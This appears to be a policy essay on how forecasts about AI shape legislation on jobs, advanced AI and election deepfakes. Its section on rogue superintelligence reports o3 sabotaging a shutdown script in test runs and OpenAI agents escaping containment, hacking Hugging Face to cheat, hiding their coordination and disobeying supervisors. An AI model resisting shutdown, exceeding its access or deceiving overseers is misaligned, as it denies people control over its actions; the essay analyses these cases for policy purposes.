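Other states have copied the idea with some improvements. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, in force since October 2026, requires employers to consider in their layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological changes. It also requires them to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027. Employers will have to tell workers when AI is responsible for a mass layoff, and the state will publish quarterly summaries and study how AI is affecting hiring. The study may be more useful than the notices, because layoff notices don't cover jobs that employers never open.

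Hawley made his remark about unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent while arguing for a federal version, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which he introduced in 2025 with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Under the bill, the Department of Labor would collect reports of layoffs linked to AI from companies and federal agencies, and publish the results. Representative Sara Jacobs, who helped introduce a House version in June 2026, argued for it by saying that "we don't yet know when, how or to what extent" AI will change the workforce.

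Jacobs gave the better reason. If experts had established that unemployment was heading for 20 per cent, collecting more data would be an oddly timid response. Hawley's overstatement did little damage here because the bill would be about as useful if he were wrong. It would be more reliable to depend less on employers' explanations and more on payroll records, which show who got hired and who didn't. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill by two Republican and two Democratic senators, partly takes this approach by calling for better government forecasts for individual occupations, though it also calls for better tracking of layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor.

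### Benefits that start at 8.5 per cent

A trigger is a clause that brings a measure into force only when a stated indicator passes a threshold. It lets legislators who disagree about a forecast vote for the same law, because those who expect no disaster also expect the law to cost very little.

On 23 October 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that the bill would let benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. The usual maximum is 26 weeks. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes the bill as one of a series that members of Congress have introduced to prepare for disruption from AI.

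The bill would be worth considering even if Amodei's forecast were completely wrong, because its trigger has nothing to do with AI. National unemployment was above 8.5 per cent in 1975, the early 1980s, 2009 to 2011 and 2020, and people who lost their jobs in any of those slumps would have benefited from the extra weeks. Congress has extended benefits in recessions many times. Since 1970 a permanent federal programme has also done so automatically in states with high unemployment, but it has often been too weak, and Congress has had to add emergency extensions. Fear of AI has given an old proposal a new chance, much as *WarGames* did for computer security.

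The national unemployment rate is a poor guide to the harm researchers have found. The gap for young workers in exposed jobs reached 19 per cent while unemployment stayed near 4 per cent. Recent graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.6 per cent in early 2026, according to SIEPR, but many of them have never had a job and so don't qualify for ordinary unemployment insurance. Wyden's bill would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people whom that insurance doesn't cover, such as gig workers. The allowance might help some graduates, and it doesn't seem to depend on the 8.5 per cent threshold.

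Another part of the bill, Transition Wages, would give up to 26 more weeks of support to people who retrain after technology has displaced them. Somebody would have to decide which workers had lost their jobs because of technology. An older government programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade had the same problem, because investigators had to establish that trade was an important cause before anyone could get help. It would be simpler to help people who need retraining regardless of why they lost their jobs.

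### Taxes on tokens and robots

Taxes on AI depend more on the forecast, because companies start paying before anyone knows whether it is right. Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026 with Jacobs and Valerie Foushee. It would tax large AI companies on their revenue from AI or on the value of the tokens they sell, whichever brings in more. Tokens are small pieces of text or other data that a model processes, and companies usually charge by the token. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2 per cent on tokens and 3 per cent on revenue when unemployment is 5 per cent or less. The rates would rise with unemployment. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in areas such as house building, infrastructure and child care.

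The bill combines an immediate tax with a trigger, but the immediate tax would not pay for many jobs. Every $100 billion of taxable revenue would yield $3 billion, enough for 50,000 jobs at $60,000 each, while unemployment of 10 per cent would mean 10 million more people out of work. The rate would have to rise far above 3 per cent for the programme to match the scale of unemployment in Casar's press release.

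Supporters of taxing robots and AI can argue that the tax would remove an existing tax advantage for machines, which would make sense even if AI never caused mass unemployment. In the United States, employers pay payroll tax on wages but can deduct much of the cost of equipment at once, so the tax system sometimes makes it cheaper to buy a machine than to keep a worker, even if the machine is no better. Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates made this argument when he called for taxes on both robots and AI tokens, saying that the system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

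But a tax on tokens is a clumsy way to remove it. A hospital that uses AI to help its nurses would bear the same tax as a call centre that uses it to replace its staff. For models that anyone can download, Casar's bill would tax companies that run them to reduce workforce costs, which again means asking employers about their motives. Because the rates rise with unemployment from any cause, AI companies would also pay more in a recession caused by a banking crisis.

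Robot taxes are even harder to define, since nobody has found a clear line between a robot and an ordinary machine. The European Parliament rejected one in 2017, when it voted on the robotics resolution that made "electronic persons" famous. Members also removed a proposal in Delvaux's draft to make companies report how much they saved by using robots, possibly for tax purposes. South Korea's government proposed a smaller change that year, a cut to a tax break for investment in automation. The press called it the world's first robot tax, although it didn't tax robots. Cutting a tax break is easier to administer than a new tax because officials already know who claims the break.

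Senator Bernie Sanders has warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and has proposed the most drastic measure, a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in those companies. The tax's value to the public would depend more on the companies' profits than on unemployment, but it would be very hard to reverse if the job forecasts were wrong.

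The public shares politicians' fears about jobs. Messages about jobs did best in the opinion tests of October 2025, and in an AP-NORC poll a year later, nearly 80 per cent of Americans said that protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. Yet while the states have passed disclosure rules, the federal taxes and benefits are still bills, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Wyden's bill would also need support from Senate Republicans.

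### Paying now or waiting for a trigger

Suppose legislators must choose between starting a programme for displaced workers now and writing a law that starts it automatically if mass job losses occur. The numbers here are invented. Starting now costs $100 billion whether or not the losses occur. The triggered version costs $5 billion to prepare. If the losses occur, it costs another $100 billion, and people suffer harms such as lost homes and interrupted careers while they wait for it to start. Both versions work equally well once running.

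The expected cost of the triggered version, in billions of dollars, is 5 + *p* × (100 + *D*), where *p* is the probability of mass job losses and *D* is the cost of the delay. The table compares a prompt trigger, whose delay costs $50 billion, with a late one, whose delay costs $400 billion.

| Probability of mass job losses | Start now | Prompt trigger | Late trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100bn | $12.5bn | $30bn |
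| 20% | $100bn | $35bn | $105bn |
| 40% | $100bn | $65bn | $205bn |
| 70% | $100bn | $110bn | $355bn |

If the trigger is prompt, waiting is cheaper unless the probability of mass job losses is above 63 per cent (95 ÷ 150). If it is late, starting now is cheaper once the probability passes 19 per cent (95 ÷ 500). Legislators who disagree about the forecast could therefore agree to wait if they trusted the trigger to be prompt. For example, a legislator who puts the probability at 20 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent would both wait with a prompt trigger, but both would start now with a late one.

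The example is too pessimistic in assuming that a programme does no good if the losses never come. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to adopt policies that can help workers today. Suppose the programme did $40 billion worth of good in ordinary times by retraining people who had lost their jobs for other reasons. Starting now would then be cheaper than using the prompt trigger if the probability of the losses were above 50 per cent, and cheaper than using the late trigger if it were above 12 per cent.

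An exaggerated forecast distorts the choice most when legislators use it to set *p*. Legislators who believe that experts project mass unemployment will want to start the programme immediately, even if waiting for a good trigger would work and cost much less. If the public later decides that the forecast was nonsense, the whole programme may lose support, including the parts that were helping people.

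A trigger set at 8.5 per cent unemployment may well respond late. The American recession that began in December 2007 started with unemployment at 5 per cent. The rate didn't pass 8.5 per cent until March 2009, when over 5 million more people were out of work than at the start. The economist Claudia Sahm has proposed a faster trigger, which responds when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. It would have responded in the first half of 2008. But a faster trigger can also give false alarms, as this one did in the summer of 2024, when unemployment drifted up without a recession.

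Neither trigger would respond to a collapse in hiring that affected only people in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now publish their figures for young workers every month, and a legislature could start a youth employment programme when the gap in those figures reached a certain size. But federal spending would depend on the records of one payroll company and on a disputed measure of exposure to AI. Tying the programme to the unemployment rate for people under 25, which the government already publishes, would be safer and would also help those who couldn't find work for reasons unrelated to AI.

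## Rogue superintelligence and laws on advanced AI

Legislators who fear that an AI system could escape human control have to define the danger themselves. Nobody publishes a measure of how close a system is to escaping, so a law cannot refer to one as it could to the official unemployment rate. Legislators usually start from popular terms such as "rogue AI" and "superintelligence". A presidential order, two Californian bills and a bill in Congress show how these terms change as they become legal text, and how opponents' exaggerations can also change that text.

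### The claim and the images

Developers train an AI system by rewarding good results, but they can't fully check what it has learned to pursue. A capable system may get around a restriction if that is an efficient way to finish its task. If such systems became much more capable than people, people might be unable to stop them. The serious argument that advanced AI could escape control rests on these points, and it doesn't assume that the AI is conscious or hates anyone.

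Researchers disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, and the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A second group, asked about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. The second question covers only some of the cases covered by the first, so its answer should not be higher, and the wording probably influenced even the experts. When Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, he said, "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity" (quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026). Many scientists do take the threat seriously, but they don't agree about it in the way "clear" implies.

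Films add malice and consciousness to the claim about rogue superintelligence, and some campaigners state it as certain. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto from each of three camps in the debate. In one of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, wrote that artificial superintelligence "will be able to destroy us", which readers could take for an established finding.

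The investor Marc Andreessen wrote the manifesto for the camp that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that he associated critics of technology with Frankenstein and the Terminator. In another 2023 essay, he argued that AI would not come alive "any more than your toaster will". That is a fair reply to the films, but it doesn't address the serious claim, which isn't about machines coming alive. Resemblance to a film plot is no evidence for or against a danger, and a reader who concludes that the whole risk is fiction has been misled as badly as one who expects robots like the Terminator.

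Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each camp's story narrows the range of policies that seem possible. Those who warn of extinction favour centralised control, Andreessen's camp rejects regulation, and some scholars who focus on present harms regard reform as futile. But Oldenburg and Papyshev use only one text from each camp, so they can show only which remedies the stories recommend. We would need to examine the bills to see what legislators did with them.

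### From a thought experiment to real incidents

In June 2023 newspapers reported that an AI-controlled American military drone had killed its operator in a simulation because the operator kept interfering with its mission. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the officer who had told the story, then explained that he had misspoken and that the scenario was a thought experiment that nobody had simulated.

Real experiments followed two years later. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged the shutdown script despite instructions to allow the shutdown. But the researchers had set up the situation to see whether this would happen, and no outsider was harmed.

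In July 2026 the public learned of an incident that did harm an outside company. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find answers that would help them complete an assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It also cites acknowledged break-ins by agents from Anthropic and Meta.

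By August 2026, it was accurate to say that AI agents had broken out of a test, deceived their developer and attacked another company, a claim that would have been false in 2023. It was still inaccurate to say that AI had turned against humanity, because the agents were cheating on a test.

Sanders and his co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, left that purpose out of their press release. They wrote that the agents had found their way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break their restrictions, and they quoted messages such as "We should obey collective". Without the assignment, the incident looks like a mutiny. The messages, like LaMDA's sentences about being afraid, are poor evidence of what the agents wanted or felt. The break-in is alarming enough without the quotations, and it is much better evidence.

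Another sentence in the release is probably true but gives a false impression. It says that AI has been used to create new viruses, and that this shows AI could help make weapons that kill tens of millions. In the best-known case, which Californian researchers published in September 2025, the viruses infect bacteria. Going from there to a human pandemic is a large step, though perhaps not an impossible one.

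Common Dreams, a progressive news site, called the incidents at the three companies "major security lapses". That phrase suggests that the remedy is better security and faster reporting, while describing the same events as "losing control" suggests that nobody should build the technology at all.

### *Mission: Impossible* and the 2023 order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Hagy and Jones (2023), in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, reported that he had recently watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a sentient, rogue AI called the Entity. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned", the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

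Reed's sentence implies that Biden was already concerned, so the headline's "key factor" overstates the evidence. Reed also said that Biden had been "impressed and alarmed" before the film, when he saw fake images of himself and his dog and heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Hagy and Jones themselves note that the order took months to prepare and that nobody had said exactly when Biden saw the film.

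The dates of other documents suggest that the film had very little influence on the content. It opened on 12 July 2023, and on 21 July seven AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments that included testing whether their models could copy themselves. Their negotiations with the White House must have started well before the film opened. Before releasing GPT-4 in March, OpenAI had already let outside researchers check whether the model could replicate itself and avoid being shut down. *WarGames* led a president to ask a question that started a policy review, whereas this review was already nearly finished.

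The order covered the risk of a rogue AI without mentioning sentience. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that posed a serious risk to security or public safety, and gave three examples of such a risk: helping amateurs to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". An investigator could look for deception in a log file without having to decide whether the model was sentient.

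The executive order required companies that trained the largest models, those using more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, to tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. The Regulatory Review's *Examining the New Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* explains that the order otherwise did little to regulate private companies directly. It set out eight principles, including privacy and civil rights, and gave federal agencies a long list of research and guidance to produce, for instance on bias in hiring and housing.

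The essay warned that future presidents could rescind the order, and President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. By then the Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules but not finished them. The order was reasonably well aimed as policy, but it was not at all durable because no statute backed it, which had nothing to do with the film. California had already copied the order's figure of 10²⁶ operations, so the figure remained in use after the order was rescinded.

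### SB 1047: catastrophe against prison

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it. The year before, the center had organised a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill and wrote about severe risks from the next generation of models.

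The bill addressed disasters smaller than extinction, defining "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, brought about in certain ways. Damage well above that threshold has already happened without AI, as the NotPetya computer worm did roughly $10 billion of damage in 2017. One of the listed ways was Wiener's version of rogue AI, in which a model acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This definition, too, required no judgment about the machine's mind.

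The final bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and some expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules.

Opponents also used a frightening image. In June 2024 Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, organised a letter warning that software developers could go to jail merely for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their products. The claim had a basis in the text, which at that stage required developers to certify to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the law. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison.

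But perjury means knowingly making a false statement. A developer who missed a danger despite careful testing would not have committed it, nor would a careless developer who honestly reported what they had done. Only someone who lied to the state about safety would have risked prison. Wiener said so publicly, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, later listed the jail claim among several misrepresentations of the bill.

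The false claim about jail may still have changed the bill. In August the legislature removed the penalty of perjury, the new agency, and most of the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic and others had asked for some of these changes on more serious grounds, so the jail claim doesn't explain all of them. The perjury clause would have been the easiest to give up, since it did little for safety and had become the most embarrassing part of the bill.

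Support for the bill in polls depended heavily on how pollsters described it. Supporters commissioned polls that described safety tests for powerful AI and found large majorities in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce told respondents that the bill would create a new regulator and that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't obey state bureaucrats. In that poll, 28 per cent supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which is more than a small start-up would spend.

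Other critics used the science fiction argument. The computer scientist Andrew Ng told the *Financial Times* that the bill created huge liabilities for "science-fiction risks". The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others raised the better objection that a developer who releases a model for anyone to download can't shut down other people's copies. The final bill required a shutdown ability only for copies the developer controlled, but some researchers still worried about liability for what strangers did with other copies.

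Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, without mentioning prison or films in his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe, but objected that the bill looked only at a model's size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a large one might be doing something harmless. This objection is reasonable. A threshold based on the number of operations used in training is easy to check, but it measures computation rather than danger, and it misses more dangerous models as training methods improve. However, Newsom did not offer a better measure, and he had been under heavy pressure from an industry that disliked any version of the bill.

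### What SB 53 kept

Newsom asked Li and two other experts to lead a working group, which recommended in June 2025 that California focus on transparency. On 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

California's SB 53 dropped the parts of SB 1047 that would have restrained developers most: the duty to be able to shut a model down, the compulsory outside audit and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All developers the law covers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each.

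SB 53 kept the risk that opponents had called science fiction, and described it more plainly than before. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incidents it lists include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

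In SB 53, the legislature kept the contested claim about runaway AI but demanded less of companies. Opponents of SB 1047 had attacked the claim most loudly, but the industry may have cared more about the demands. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which suggests that companies could accept a law about runaway AI if it mostly required them to publish what they were already writing.

The Hugging Face incident is the sort of event the definition was written for. It apparently killed and injured nobody, so only the clause on deception could apply. The agents hid what they were doing. Lawyers could argue over whether the safety exercise was designed to provoke this concealment, and whether the concealment showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Both questions are hard, but people can answer them from records of what the agents did and what the exercise was for.

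Federal drafters have borrowed some of this vocabulary. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "frontier developer" among the terms the draft defines, along with a term for independent bodies that would verify companies' safety work. California is also pursuing outside checks. Newsom signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

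### Banning superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means a theoretical AI that surpasses both current models and any future system that only equals human reasoning. In October 2025, Hinton, Bengio and many others called for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. In March 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted this appeal in full in a draft bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres.

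The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September 2026, proposes a permanent, unconditional ban on superintelligence. Their summary defines superintelligence as a system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

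The words "match" and "broad range" made this definition very wide. GPT-4 passed a long list of university and professional exams in March 2023, and someone could have argued that it already matched human performance across a broad range of tasks. The summary also didn't specify which humans a system had to match. A system can easily be better than the average person at law, chemistry and chess but worse than any specialist. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a new AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he called the proposal naive about how hard such comparisons are.

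The text that followed on 23 September was narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system now had to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The other half of the definition covered systems able to plan and carry out the "destruction or disempowerment" of humanity, an ability nobody can safely test for.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Running 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days and 10²⁶ in 290 days. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so a hostile president could prolong it by not hiring anyone. Once the pause ended, companies would need a charter from the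 department.

| Text | Size threshold (operations) | How it describes AI escaping control | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Evades human oversight by deception | Companies report safety tests |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10²⁶, and $100 million | Acts with little oversight in a way that would be a serious crime for a person | Safety plans, audits, shutdown ability |
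| SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Evades the control of its developer or user | Published frameworks, incident reports |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 (not passed) | 10²⁵, for the pause | Can destroy or disempower humanity | Ban, pause, up to 20 years in prison |

The sponsors have a better case than their definitions suggest. They point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and they want a law that holds the companies to those promises. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar adds that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. Fortune quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who support the ban. The engineer considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the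 current path.

Opponents made the bill sound even broader than it was. Marcus reproduces a post with 309,000 views that read "All AI development in the United States will be paused". This was false. Casar explained that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The president of ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, called "banning advances in artificial intelligence" a profound mistake that would deprive families of medical progress and lower prices (ITIF, 2026). Some of those gains would come from systems the bill leaves alone, but others might well come from the ones it would pause.

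### Would it outlaw the AI people already use?

Reason's objection depends on a different part of the bill, which also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and any one of them is enough for a ban. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, in Roll Call's summary, include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying its own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally.

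The sponsors said in their press release for the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current AI.

The objection is strong. A defence lawyer could reply that a press release is not a legal finding, and that automating "the process" of AI research means doing all of it, not just helping. But the phrase "greatly accelerate" would remain. Reason reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR, published in November 2026, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. Most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. Read literally, the first trait might even cover Google's use of neural networks to design other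 neural networks in 2017.

Deception is no easier to limit. In 2022 Meta built Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, and other researchers later documented it lying to its human opponents. Breaking promises in a board game is little sign that a program is on the way to taking over the world. Unless the bill's full definition of deception excludes such cases, the bill treats Cicero and the Hugging Face agents alike.

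Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison under this bill, and Reason points out that the criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The claim that AI developers risked prison for carelessness, which was false about SB 1047 in 2024, is broadly true of this bill.

Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is less convincing, since American law makes it a crime to possess smallpox virus even if the owner never uses it, and few people object. Sanders and Casar compare their penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, but competent laboratories will all agree on whether a sample is smallpox or enriched uranium, and nobody has such a test for a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence.

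Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute. Under it, developers could keep building limited tools, but before building systems with more intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would have to show an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. This moves the burden of proof to the company and gives it a reason to work on safety. Somebody would still have to decide what "high assurance" means, but regulators already make comparable judgements about reactors and aircraft, and failing to meet the standard would lead to a delay rather than prison.

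The act is unlikely to pass, and Casar is already considering a shorter bill. In November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this might win Republican votes. Recursive self-improvement is less far-fetched than it was in the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good first described an "intelligence explosion", because AI now measurably speeds up its own development, though people still direct that work. The existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, so a skinny bill would need to add a definition. It could, for example, require a named person to approve each new model before an AI system starts to train it, a rule that an inspector could check.

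Not all Republicans oppose such laws. Josh Hawley's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Such a programme might eventually supply the tests that a ban would need.

### When everything is superintelligence

While Sanders was trying to ban superintelligence as a threat, Trump was applying the word to all AI and treating it as a prize that America should reach before China. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would say "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", and Roll Call quotes his prediction that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

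On 29 September Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. Under the general definition Congress adopted in 2020, AI includes, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. This definition covers even a spam filter, so official language now calls spam filters "Super Intelligence" too.

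The new name shouldn't affect statutes that define their own terms. It could cause trouble in contracts, grant conditions, agency guidance and other documents that don't, because it may be unclear whether "Super Intelligence" means a frontier model or ordinary mail-sorting software. It also makes the Sanders bill harder to explain. A voter who has learned from the government that all AI is Super Intelligence will think that "ban superintelligence" means banning even spam filters. Trump's stated reason for the name doesn't suggest that he intended this confusion.

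### How a word stretches or shrinks a law

When a popular term makes a law broader, it is mostly because drafters try to define the term. People picture rogue AI as a machine that deceives, hacks and improves itself, so drafters list these traits, but each one also occurs in much more ordinary software. The law's scope then depends heavily on whether the list uses "or" or "and". Suppose there are six traits, and 30 per cent of AI systems have each one, independently of the others. A law that bans systems with any of the traits covers 88 per cent of systems (1 − 0.7⁶), while one that requires all six covers 0.07 per cent (0.3⁶). In reality the traits tend to occur together, so the gap would be smaller, but "or" would still ban far more systems than "and". Phrases such as "could lead to" and "can easily be modified" extend the law further, to systems that don't have the trait yet.

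Courts can also use a term's popular meaning to read a law more narrowly than its text. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread irritating chemicals on her rival's car, mailbox and door, causing a minor burn. Federal law defined a chemical weapon so broadly that almost any toxic chemical qualified if used to hurt people. The Supreme Court refused to apply the law to her, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she did chemical warfare. A judge might similarly refuse to treat a Diplomacy program as a precursor of superintelligence. In a criminal case, the judge could also strike down a definition too vague to give people fair warning.

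But companies have to decide what to build before any judge has ruled. A cautious company would follow the broadest reading of the law and abandon harmless projects, while a reckless one would rely on the narrowest and keep building the systems that worried Congress. SB 53's duty to report a model that deceives its developer leaves less room for relying on a narrow reading, because it describes an event that the developer can check for in its own records.

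## Election deepfakes and the cost of failed predictions

A forecast about an election is much easier to check than the fear of rogue superintelligence, which isn't tied to a date. Before the 2024 elections, many experts and officials warned that AI would flood voters with deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, videos or recordings of people. That didn't happen in 2024, but several states had already passed laws against election deepfakes.

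### The forecasts for 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe short-term risk in the world and said AI was amplifying it. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), people expected that year's American presidential election to be the "first AI election", with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud everywhere.

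Some of these claims are easier to test than others. The Forum's ranking came from a survey about all kinds of false information, and no election result could refute it. Researchers can count the deepfakes that somebody notices. Testing the boldest forecast, that fakes would swing an election, would also require evidence about how people voted.

The forecasters got an example two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, when thousands of voters received a phone call in which a deepfake of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, a New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and the call stood out partly because nobody repeated the tactic.

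### Counting the fakes

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases that *WIRED* magazine had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They judged whether each was meant to deceive. For those that were, they estimated what it would have cost to make a similar fake without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

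They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the cases. These included parodies, chatbots that got facts wrong, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his voice. The other 39 were deceptive, but imitating any of them without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Four of those were financial scams, which leaves 35 deceptive political fakes in a year of elections on several continents. Cruder methods, such as slowing down a speech or cutting a word out of it, were far more common. One American project found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI content.

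Kapoor and Narayanan classified the cases themselves, having already predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, so other people might have classified some differently. *WIRED* could list only fakes that somebody had spotted, although the German Marshall Fund's separate list, which covered a longer period, had just 133 entries. The cost argument is also less decisive than it looks, because a few hundred dollars is a trivial sum for a presidential campaign but buys a few hundred fakes at $1 each. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that making a fake was never the hard part, since it still has to reach people, and those who believe it mostly agreed with its message already.

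Other researchers reached similar conclusions. VICE reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections it studied. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI drove neither of two major false stories late in the American campaign, one about immigrants eating pets and one about hurricane relief.

Counting deceptive fakes can miss other kinds of influence. NPR (2024) describes a video in which Suharto, the Indonesian dictator who died in 2008, endorsed the Golkar party's candidates. Viewers must have known he was dead, but the video may still have made them fonder of him. Golkar supported his former son-in-law, who became president. The same report includes the view that fakes polluted the information environment until people "just started to give up".

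### The midterms of 2026

Two years later, AI-made political ads had become common in the United States. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, put spending on them at about $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project counted 33 such ads by May 2026, with $19.7 million in spending (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*), and 164 by early September, with almost $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the total was more than 3,000 times that of 2024 and that 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

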